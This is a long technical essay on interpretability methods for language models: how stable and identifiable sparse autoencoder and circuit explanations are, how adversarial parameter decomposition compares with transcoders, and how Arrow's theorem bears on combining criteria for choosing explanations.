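These results show that many latents have recognisable parts, but not that the network builds its representation of Einstein from them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on. It is also an SAE itself, so its units may also depend on the chosen seed and size. However, the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on the network's activations.

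Disagreement between dictionary sizes is less damaging than disagreement between seeds, because a small dictionary may describe the network coarsely and a large one finely, and both descriptions can be true. A difference in detail cannot explain why two SAEs of the same size disagree. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task. A similar test for parameter components is whether the number in use levels off when the method is allowed more of them.

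### Every explanation that passes

Rerunning a method shows only what its search tends to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to let them list the candidate explanations and count how many passed the usual tests. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. They treated two explanations as incompatible if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but give different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network.

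Researchers who follow the "where-then-what" strategy find a circuit first and then interpret its parts. Those who follow the "what-then-where" strategy start with an algorithm, as in causal abstraction.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had 536 interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns logic gates to neurons in a way that fits their activations. For the other strategy, they tested two algorithms:

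(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms compute differently: after its first step, the first algorithm no longer distinguishes the input (0, 1) from (1, 0), while the second no longer distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1). Yet both matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 minimal ways of matching them to groups of neurons. This is partly because a group of neurons can stand for a variable as long as some of its activations count as 0 and others as 1.

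As network size increased, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for one strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in a case based on the MNIST digits.

These totals may exaggerate the difficulty, since some circuits may differ only in a redundant neuron. Preferring simpler explanations would remove many of these, but it would not decide between the two XOR algorithms, because each uses three gates. Finding the same circuit repeatedly also does not show that it explains the network better than the others, since a search with no random steps would return the same one of the 85 circuits every time, even though the other 84 would fit the network's answers just as well.

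Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Some philosophers of science hold that several explanations can coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. That does not resolve these cases, where the question and the kind of simplification are both fixed. A more pragmatic reply is that any explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network, but this does not establish which algorithm the network uses. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria for people who think understanding requires a unique explanation, and mention a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

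### A network that has learned nothing

If a method finds equally convincing units in an untrained network, its success on a trained one is not evidence of anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with itself before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent input.

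From each SAE, 100 latents were scored by automated interpretation. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random inputs scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may already be in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties such as which word is present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

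Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the sparse list z stays the same, so an SAE could still recover it. A real network also has nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments these seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE might therefore be correctly describing the little that a random network does. This makes their result stronger evidence against the score than against the SAE.

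Latents in the later layers of trained models did, however, respond to a wider variety of tokens than those in random models, which mostly responded to one token or a few. Earlier studies had also found clearer differences. Trenton Bricken and others reported that interpretation scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smaller models. Adam Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

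*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and makes part of the SAE random. One baseline leaves the dictionary directions at their random starting values and trains only the rest of the SAE. A second lets the directions move but keeps their cosine with the starting values at 0.8 or above. A third fixes the part of the SAE that determines which inputs activate each latent. In Gemma-2-2B, the second baseline scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and the two were about equally good for editing facts such as which country a city is in.

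Those close results come from the least restricted baseline, whose directions can turn by up to 37 degrees. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same design and 58% for the baseline with fully frozen directions. Learning the directions therefore improves the SAE, although some of the usual scores barely show it. The study presents its findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

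Stability is a better check. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents' descriptions could still score highly. This is good evidence that stability measures something that interpretation scores miss.

### When stability comes from the method

Some methods may score better on stability for reasons unrelated to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE designs, each with the same number of latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. A ReLU SAE penalises the total activity of its latents, a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active ones, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity.

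| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At this level of sparsity, the more stable designs explained less of the variance. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Stability and accuracy conflict here, as Kuhn described, and neither study gives a reason to prefer one to the other.

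There may be a way around the conflict between stability and reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But this requires training several SAEs to get one, and selecting latents for stability gives the dictionary an advantage on stability tests. The extra training also made some latents less stable, which suggests that less reproducible directions can help with reconstruction.

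A method can also be stable because its assumptions prevent its results from varying. If every researcher froze an SAE's directions at the same random values, their dictionaries would match perfectly, whatever the network. Google did a milder version of this when it used the same seed for all its Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains why other researchers found such good matches between latents in neighbouring layers. Principal components are the same in every run because a formula determines them. Yet in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, they located three of the four variables in Llama less accurately than single entries of the residual stream did.

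The result also depends on what the researcher repeats. Neurons are perfectly stable if one examines the same network twice, since the method doesn't have to learn them. If one retrains the network, a neuron or head may have no counterpart in the new one. In *SMolLM*, for example, different heads handled brackets in different training runs. An advocate of neurons could choose the first test and a critic the second. Stability can therefore serve as a shared criterion only if both sides agree on what to repeat and how similar two units must be to count as the same.

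Researchers could partly correct for this by measuring a unit's stability on both a trained network and a random one, and giving credit only for the difference. Neurons, principal components and frozen directions are just as reproducible in a random network, so they would get no credit. TopK SAEs would get some, because most of their stability disappears when the network is random.

Even this comparison cannot show that a stable unit is one the network itself uses. In the coloured-shapes example, the pressure for sparsity could lead every large SAE to learn a latent for "blue square", even though the network represents colour and shape separately. That latent would reappear with every seed and would be absent for a random network that represented neither property.

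## A full comparison of weight components with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues directly compared their parameter subcomponents with transcoders on sparsity, accuracy, interpretability and stability in one small language model. They were not neutral, because they developed the weight method, trained the transcoders used for comparison, and half of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company.

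### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version by three of the same researchers. VPD is stricter in requiring that any pieces an input does not need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

The method works as follows:

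1. Split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. Train a second network, the causal importance function, to give each subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 at every token. A subcomponent with g = 1 is necessary there, and one with g = 0 is not.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A necessary subcomponent stays fully on, an unnecessary one can take any strength, and one with g = 0.6 can fall no lower than 0.6.
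4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from the original output. This is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Training sets r both at random, as in the earlier method, and by searching for the values that damage the output most. VPD is named after this search.

To see why the combinations matter, suppose that subcomponent A adds 5 to a token's logit and subcomponent B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts together could dismiss them both. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. The requirement also rules out a lookup table, in which each component reproduces the model's output on one training text and is marked as unnecessary everywhere else. This would reconstruct every output perfectly but explain nothing. It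 fails when the other components can be switched on at any time, because they interfere with the output.

The training loss has five terms:

loss = β₁ × worst-case error + β₂ × random-mask error + β₃ × importance + β₄ × frequency + β₅ × remainder

The first two terms are the KL divergences under the two kinds of mask. The importance term sums gᵖ over all subcomponents and averages over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. The last term keeps the remainder small, so that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original matrix.

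The frequency term is included because two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a rank-one matrix, and the importance term does not favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed some subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs. For a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens in a batch, the frequency term adds a penalty of log₂(1 + n) per use. One subcomponent used 1,000 times has a total penalty of 1,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9,967, while two used 500 times each have a combined penalty of 1,000 × log₂ 501 ≈ 8,969, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that this term or the others they chose are the best options.

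The decomposition covers 28 million of the model's 67 million weights, as Bushnaq and colleagues note in their announcement. It leaves out the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back.

### Sparsity against loss

For the main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLPs at once and measured the rise in loss. Their per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had between 8 and 64 active latents. Since one latent is not obviously equivalent to one subcomponent, they counted active units in three ways:

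- Units per module, which means latents for a transcoder and subcomponents for a weight matrix.
- Units per MLP, which allows for the two matrices in each MLP and for cross-layer latents that write to several layers.
- Numbers in the active units. In this model, a subcomponent of an MLP's first matrix consists of 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. A per-layer latent has 1,536, and a cross-layer latent that writes to all four layers has 3,840.

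For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with their usual training did, under all three ways of counting units. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the method of counting, but it could still depend on the training. VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output, which is what the test measures, whereas transcoders usually learn to reproduce the output of each MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this is arguably unfair to transcoders, and they trained new ones to reproduce the final output.

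Each new transcoder can receive either the input its MLP receives in the original model (clean input) or an input that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss for both options.

| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
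| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD therefore has no general advantage when the objectives match. With only 16 active latents, transcoders trained and tested on clean inputs raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders did badly when the test differed from their training, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Per-layer transcoders trained one at a time were less fragile. Using one alone raised the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19, but using all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

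Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of imitating the MLPs. They attribute VPD's higher loss in some of the matched tests to its being faithful to the model. This is plausible, because a perfect imitation of an MLP would do well in both tests. However, VPD's training masks random subsets of the matrices, which creates situations similar to both tests, while each transcoder was trained for only one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report results for a transcoder trained on a mixture, so part of VPD's consistency may come from its more varied training.

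The transcoders were also trained on less text than VPD, 500 million tokens compared with about 13 billion, calculated from VPD's listed batch size and number of steps. More text might not have helped the transcoders, but training both on equal amounts would have removed the doubt. VPD also relies on a causal importance function that, from its listed dimensions, has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. This function uses activations from every decomposed matrix and from the whole text, including later tokens, whereas a per-layer transcoder selects its latents from a single vector. None of the three counts includes the computation that selects the active units.

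### Interpretability

Intruder detection tests whether a unit responds to one recognisable kind of text. A language model reads several passages on which the unit is active and one on which it is not, and tries to pick out the odd one. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

VPD's scores depend heavily on which subcomponents count as active. They were much lower when any importance above zero counted than when the threshold was 0.1. At 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders with the usual training, and better than those trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the higher threshold by pointing out that it barely affects accuracy, since keeping only subcomponents with an importance above 0.1 gives a loss of 2.95, compared with 2.94 for all those above zero. That is a good reason, but they chose the threshold for their own method and describe no similar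 filter for the transcoder latents.

Transcoders with the usual training were about as interpretable as VPD but less accurate at a given sparsity. Those trained on the final output could match VPD's accuracy but were less interpretable. No single kind of transcoder equalled VPD on both measures, which is probably the strongest result in VPD's favour.

### The number of live units

Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether VPD divides its units more finely when it has more of them, as an SAE does. They ran it with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times its usual number of subcomponents. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens, and sparsity and loss hardly changed. In contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them.

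The reason is how the method is trained. Suppose a mechanism contributes 4 to some later quantity, and the method replaces it with two near-copies, one for legal texts and one for recipes. On a legal text, the recipe copy counts as unnecessary, so a mask may switch it on. The contribution then rises to about 8, which increases the output error, so training penalises the split.

A second check gives weaker support. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a unit as split if more than one unit in a larger dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. By this measure, 57.0% of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder were split, compared with 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. But a subcomponent with no close counterpart in the other run cannot count as split, and VPD's subcomponents vary a good deal between runs. The next table shows the average similarity between a unit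 and its best match under a different random seed.

| Units | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions read from the input | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written to the output | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.35 |
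| VPD before training | 0.13 |

Transcoders with their usual training are clearly more stable than VPD. The VPD runs produce roughly the same number of subcomponents, but the subcomponents themselves are much less consistent. The number also depends on the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that too small a frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each do several jobs. They are unsure how much agreement between seeds matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a flat count is evidence against needless splitting, but it doesn't show that VPD has found the only right units.

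### How much of the model the pieces recover

The accuracy of the full decomposition depends on which subcomponents stay on. Bushnaq and colleagues report the loss and the "pretraining compute recovered". To calculate the latter, they find the point in the original model's training at which its loss matched the decomposed model's, and divide the compute used up to that point by the total training compute.

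| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% figure shows that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights, but it doesn't measure whether VPD has picked the right ones for each input. The relevant result for the claim that an average token needs only 205 subcomponents is the 11.8% row, where the loss is 0.23 higher than the original model's. That increase lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. Random masks do better partly because they leave the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents at half strength on average.

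OpenAI researchers recovered 10% when they replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. VPD's 11.8% looks respectable beside that because VPD replaces every layer, but the models differ so much that the comparison is only a rough guide. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they could easily have trained for almost perfect scores in the rows that use only the important subcomponents. They chose not to because a decomposition can do well on those tests without capturing how the model works.

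They consider worst-case masks the most important test, and the decomposition is fragile under them. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging mask, the KL divergence was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the last two results are worse than random guessing. All the damage came from altering parts that were unnecessary according to the decomposition.

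Some fragility is acceptable. If 10,000 idle mechanisms each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random, together they usually shift it by only about 1, so an explanation can reasonably ignore them. But an adversary who removes all the negative ones shifts the logit by about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversarial search use the same removals for every text in a batch, so that it cannot exploit noise in individual texts. The results above include this safeguard, with 128 texts in the batch, so noise is a less convincing excuse for the fragility they show. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible.

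They admit that they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model. This is sensible, but it means the same decomposition can be robust enough for one purpose but not for another.

The strict test reveals mistakes that lenient ones miss. In the example where the model closes an angle bracket, removing the circuit's attention output subcomponents in one layer cut the full model's probability for > from 0.547 to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same subcomponents from their circuit, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1 when they used the importance values as masks.

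### Attention and editing

VPD can decompose attention layers, which transcoders for MLPs do not cover. In one layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, each spread across several heads, that together direct attention to recent tokens. When they removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Covering attention layers counts in VPD's favour on Kuhn's criterion of scope.

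It also partly answers a reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement, who worried that the method depends on mechanisms being useful on only a few tokens, when the most important ones may be active on many. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, so VPD can find mechanisms that are nearly always in use. It is harder to tell whether VPD divides such mechanisms correctly.

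As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They took a subcomponent that was important on the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it writes to, so that it promoted the letter "o". For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters to make the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change in the surrounding text than the hand edit did, but more across the whole dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both.

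The hand edit is still impressive for a first attempt without any training, though Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because several subcomponents dealt only with emoticons. They did not try the same edit with a transcoder latent, so the experiment doesn't help us choose between the two units.

### Tests by other researchers

The evidence from outside the team is mixed. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied a version of the earlier method to GPT-2 small, using two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. They found subcomponents in the first MLP that were active only on one athlete's name. Suppressing these in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. This supports the idea that weight components can correspond to specific pieces of knowledge,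 but the study is small and qualitative and does not compare the method with transcoders. Christensen and Smith also warn that, with so little data, a decomposition can add new computations to components that the examples do not use.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the published subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter model itself. It got better results after restricting the fine-tuning to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This result is encouraging but is a single informal case.

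Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They trained VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with a kind of transcoder and with their own method, ASPD, in which one set of latents both describes the activations and determines which weight components are on. Besides intruder detection, they tested edits by removing the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen SAE latent. They measured how well the change was confined to that latent relative to removing random components, so a ratio above 1 is better than random.

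| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection: VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Intruder detection: transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Intruder detection: ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Edit ratio: VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Edit ratio: transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Edit ratio: ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

VPD was at or near chance on intruder detection in the two larger models and no better than random at editing in any model. Raising the importance threshold to 0.1 had helped a lot in the original study, but it did not make VPD perform well in the larger models.

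These results are a serious reason to doubt that VPD scales well, but they come from researchers with a rival method, and their setting may not suit VPD. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the matrices together. Cao and colleagues also used the same sparsity coefficient for all three models, although VPD's inventors say that it often needs tuning. Poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a variant that adjusted the sparsity automatically and also learned to reproduce the matrix's output still scored only 25% and 24% in the larger models. The editing test measures effects on SAE latents, which may favour methods that learn from activations. In a fairer test, each team would tune its own method on the same model, and a third team would score both.

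Cao and colleagues also question whether weight components and transcoder latents are as different as the comparison implies. The directions that a transcoder latent reads and writes together form a rank-one matrix, so on this view a transcoder is already a kind of parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues require the matrices in their decomposition to add up to the model's weights, but transcoders have no such requirement.

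### Which description should be shortest

Transcoders are designed to give short descriptions of the activations, and VPD is designed to give short descriptions of the weights that matter on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that researchers want a short description of the computation, including the nonlinear steps that lead from the input to the output, and that neither kind of description is quite that. They regard the length of the list of weights as a stand-in for the length of the description researchers want.

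Suppose two subcomponents write the signals a and b, each 0 or 1, to an MLP. If each signal has its own neuron, the neurons output max(0, a) and max(0, b), and a reader can study them separately. If the signals share one neuron that outputs max(0, a + b − 1), that neuron is active only when both signals are 1. Both cases have the same number of subcomponents, but in the second case the reader also has to learn how the signals interact.

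The circuits that Bushnaq and colleagues draw do not fill this gap, because the graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but are not enough to calculate the model's output. All three ways of counting active units in the comparison have the same limitation, so the method that scores better on sparsity could still leave the more complicated computation to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Their preliminary analysis suggests that subcomponents interact at neurons in simpler ways than in the worst case, but they did not make the same measurement for transcoder latents.

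## Whether the criteria can be combined into one verdict

Neither weight components nor transcoders won every test in the comparison by Bushnaq and colleagues, so anyone who wants an overall verdict needs a rule for combining the results. One simple rule treats each criterion as a voter. Suppose, in an invented case, that three criteria rank explanations in terms of neurons (N), SAE latents read as features (F) and parameter components (P):

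| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | N | F | P |
| Simplicity | F | P | N |
| Fruitfulness | P | N | F |

Two of the three criteria rank N above F, two rank F above P, and two rank P above N. Majority voting produces no winner, because each method loses to one of the others.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that scores 23 language models on 57 subjects. In formal logic, accuracy ranks GPT-4 first, Qwen1.5 second and GPT-3.5 third. Response time ranks them Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and answer length ranks them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. A search over sets of three metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. The 23 models form 1,771 sets of three, so this result shows that cycles are easy to find but not that most comparisons are cyclic.

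Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but adding a method can reverse the order of two others. If we compare only N and F in the invented case, their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so N is ahead. When we add P, all three average 2. If we then add a variant of P that ranks just behind it on every criterion, the averages become 2 for P, 2.33 for F, 2.67 for N and 3 for the variant. F is now ahead of N, although we have learned nothing new about either. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects. In one of them, adding a model less accurate than the 15 already listed moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

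The result of a vote also depends on the number of voters, which here are the criteria. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that theory choice, unlike an election, has no principled list of voters. In the table, N beats F by two votes to one. If we count Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three measures of simplicity as separate criteria, and all three favour F, F wins three to two.

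### Arrow's theorem applied to theories

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond these two voting rules. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies his theorem to science by treating criteria as voters and theories as candidates. The rule takes in one ranking per criterion and returns an overall ranking, which may include ties but not cycles. Okasha argues that a reasonable rule should meet Arrow's four conditions:

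- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns an overall ranking whatever the criteria's rankings are.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks one theory above another, the overall ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no criterion is so powerful that whenever it ranks one theory above another, the overall ranking does too.

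Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three alternatives. Majority voting fails because it doesn't always return a ranking, and average rank fails the independence condition.

This differs from Kuhn's view that there are many acceptable rules and no neutral way to choose among them. If Kuhn is right, philosophers could look for further conditions that narrow the choice, or accept that two rational scientists may use different rules. Neither response helps if no rule is acceptable.

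Okasha considers some simple ways to avoid the impossibility result. Majority voting meets all the conditions when there are only two theories, but scientists often have more to choose from. Interpretability researchers do too, since Bushnaq and colleagues alone tested several kinds of transcoder. Asking only for the best theory instead of a full ranking doesn't help much either, because similar impossibility results hold under reasonable assumptions.

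Another possibility is a dictatorship of accuracy, which ranks explanations by accuracy and uses simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that data contain errors, so a theory that fits the data perfectly may be fitting the errors. A network's outputs on a fixed prompt contain little measurement error, but a circuit can still fit chance features of the prompts that researchers used to find it. A dictatorship of accuracy would also favour Ayonrinde and Jaburi's complete record of a network's calculations over any explanation with even a slight error.

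### Scores that can be compared

Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, who noticed that Arrow's rules use very little information. A ranking can show that N is more accurate than F, but not by how much, or whether the difference matters more than F's advantage in simplicity. Sen replaced rankings with numerical scores and found that knowing the size of the differences on each criterion is not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Some comparison between criteria is also necessary.

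Whether a comparison of combined scores means anything depends on which changes to a score preserve its information. Converting metres to feet multiplies every length by a constant, while converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also moves the zero. A sound rule for combining scores should give the same ranking after any such change.

Weighted sums can fail this test on ordinary interpretability scores. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0. The explanation in neurons has a loss of 3.1 and a simplicity score of 0.50, while the explanation in latents has a loss of 3.3 and a simplicity score of 0.55. We add loss recovered to simplicity with equal weights, and change only the ablation that defines zero accuracy. Setting activations to zero gives a loss of 10.0, and setting them to their mean gives 5.0.

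| Ablation | N: accuracy + simplicity | F: accuracy + simplicity | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.986 + 0.50 = 1.486 | 0.957 + 0.55 = 1.507 | F |
| Mean | 0.950 + 0.50 = 1.450 | 0.850 + 0.55 = 1.400 | N |

Both versions of the accuracy score contain the same information about N and F, but the difference between N's and F's scores is 3.5 times as large with mean ablation, so using mean ablation in effect gives accuracy more weight.

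Multiplying scores avoids this problem. Suppose N needs 400 units and F needs 200. Multiplying the rise in loss by the number of units gives 0.1 × 400 = 40 for N and 0.3 × 200 = 60 for F, so N wins because lower is better. Measuring loss in bits instead of nats multiplies both results by the same number, so it cannot change the order. This illustrates Okasha's point that criteria can have separate scales, provided that each has a natural zero and no negative values. We can then compare percentage changes, such as N's 67% smaller rise in loss and 100% more units relative to F.

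Multiplying scores works only if each is measured from its natural zero. If we use the total loss instead of the rise, N scores 3.1 × 400 = 1,240 and F scores 3.3 × 200 = 660, so F wins. Some interpretability scores also have a misleading zero. In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, transcoders scored 54% on intruder detection, about one and a half times VPD's 37%. But guessing scores 20%, and the transcoders beat guessing by twice as much as VPD did.

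Multiplication doesn't determine the weights either. Someone who cares more about simplicity could square the number of units, which gives 16,000 for N and 12,000 for F, so F ranks first. Both formulas meet Sen's versions of Arrow's conditions. As Okasha acknowledges, avoiding Arrow's result this way may bring back Kuhn's problem of having too many acceptable rules.

Stegenga doubts that this way out is often available. Scientists can say that one theory is more fruitful than another, but he thinks it is meaningless to compare the sizes of differences in fruitfulness with each other or with differences in simplicity. He also claims that two criteria must share a scale to be compared. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replies that separate scales with natural zeros are enough, and he is right about the mathematics. Okasha sees little disagreement between himself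 and Stegenga about how often such scales are available in science.

Interpretability criteria differ in how well defined their scales are. A rise in loss and a count of units both have a natural zero, though people dispute what to count. There is no agreed scale for how useful a label is for discovering unexpected behaviour.

*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes using grades instead of numbers to avoid the impossibility, and Boyer Kassem (2026) also works with grades in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three-grade rubric could supply such grades. But combining them would require a top grade for accuracy to mean as much as a top grade for simplicity, so comparing the criteria would still depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the rubric.

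### Whether bits are the common scale

Two of Okasha's examples show what a common scale can achieve. Bayesians rank theories by multiplying prior probability by the probability that the theory gives to the evidence. In statistics, the Akaike criterion scores a hypothesis by

log-likelihood − number of free parameters

where the likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The numbers in both rules have fixed meanings, so nobody can rescale one criterion without changing the information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hard-to-vary formula has the same form as Akaike's, with a measure of complexity in place of the number of parameters. If an explanation of length k bits has a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, their formula also gives the same ranking as the Bayesian rule.

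Bits therefore let us compare accuracy with simplicity once we have fixed the data and the code. But the choice of data can determine how much weight accuracy and simplicity each get. In the earlier GPT-2 example, errors in the activations take far more bits to encode than errors in the predictions, so a researcher who describes activations will accept far more latents than one who describes predictions.

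The amount of data matters too. Suppose one explanation takes 6,000 more bits to state than another but saves 0.60 bits per prompt when predicting the model's failures. Its total is shorter only after 10,000 prompts. A researcher with a fixed collection of prompts can calculate the total, but there is no fixed number of future prompts. With an unlimited number, any saving per prompt eventually outweighs any difference in length, so predictive accuracy decides the ranking and simplicity only breaks ties.

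Bits are the most promising common scale for comparing only accuracy and length, but they don't cover the whole list of criteria. We can express fruitfulness as prediction in bits, but we have no rule for deciding how many bits it is worth to detect harmful requests or to find the same latents under another seed. Stegenga similarly objects that the Bayesian and Akaike rules leave out fruitfulness and scope. A Bayesian could let such virtues influence the prior probability, but would then need a rule for combining them into one number, and Stegenga argues that Arrow's problem would return there.

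### Limits on the possible rankings

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, questions the condition of unrestricted domain. If simplicity is a fixed property of each theory, new data can change which theory fits better but not which is simpler. A rule for combining the criteria need only cover rankings that can occur. Seven theories have 47,293 possible rankings, including ties, so two criteria can produce about 2.2 billion combinations. In Morreau's small model of science, at most 511 of these can occur.

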